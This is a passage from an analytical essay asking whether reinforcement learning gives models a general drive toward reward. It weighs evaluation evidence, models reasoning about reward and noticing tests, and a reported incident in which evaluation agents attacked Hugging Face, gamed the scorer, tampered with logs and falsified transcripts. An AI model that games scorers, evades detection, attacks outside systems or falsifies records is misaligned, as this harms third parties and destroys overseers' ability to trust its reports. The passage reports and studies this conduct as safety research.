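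METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer such tendencies, since that model might have learned to evade detection. A fall in observed cheating would therefore not be clear evidence that the drive behind it had weakened.

Models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and *Physics of RL* reports that reasoning about reward has also emerged in real training runs without anyone aiming for it. But Turner notes that a model might mean several things when it writes that an action will earn more reward. It could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase from text about AI. It could also want reward as a means to something else, or for its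 own sake. Turner argued against only the last possibility. In a forum comment as TurnTrout, he made a similar point about OpenAI's research on written reasoning, saying that the model was optimizing for things like passing the tests.

Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. These rates don't show how strongly either model pursues reward, because a model can notice a test without trying to score well, or try to score well without mentioning the test.

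*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a much weaker drive in an experiment that used only reinforcement learning. The model learned a wide range of gaming strategies and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it had only "some light drive" to use them over honest attempts. The gaming spread very little beyond cases where success or reward was fairly easy to get. This is what shard theory would predict, and it is the best evidence here against the pursuit of reward becoming dominant. But it comes from one training process, and if the selection argument is right, enough variety in the tasks would change the result.

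Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes misalignment in current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. This is an informed opinion about the trend, and the same behaviour could also come from a growing collection of separate drives.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating what the agents had been doing, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and the investigators reconstructed their motive as wanting to understand how the evaluation's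 scorer worked. Greenblatt's summary (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

A drive toward the score was therefore strong enough to guide long, coordinated planning. The agents also went beyond hardcoding an answer and tried to influence how the scorer judged them. That comes close to Turner's third condition, but the incident doesn't pass his test. A score in an evaluation is a reward only if someone trains on it, and a single evaluation is weak evidence of how the agents would behave in other tasks. Cybersecurity evaluations also require looking for weaknesses in software, so a narrower drive, reinforced in similar exercises, could have produced much of the same behaviour.

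Other drives were still at work in some of the agents. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation* pointed to one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed one part of the plan after contributing to earlier parts. This second agent seems to have had competing drives, with an objection that became active only when the plan reached a particular kind of act. Its veto did not stop the attack as a whole, and more than half the agents joined in.

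The investigators also had to treat the agents' own accounts with caution. noze reports that the agents had falsified 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. One of the readers noted that the agents' reasoning described this as a way to trick the automated scorer, not people. That motive fits a drive toward the score, but the evidence for it comes from the same kind of record the agents were falsifying.

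Tracing the behaviour back through training would be more informative. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether such misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning. If the agents had earned reward for fooling scorers only in cybersecurity exercises, a context-activated drive would be the simpler explanation. If removing those exercises made little difference, and agents trained on unrelated tasks still targeted the scorer, that would be much better evidence for a general drive toward reward.
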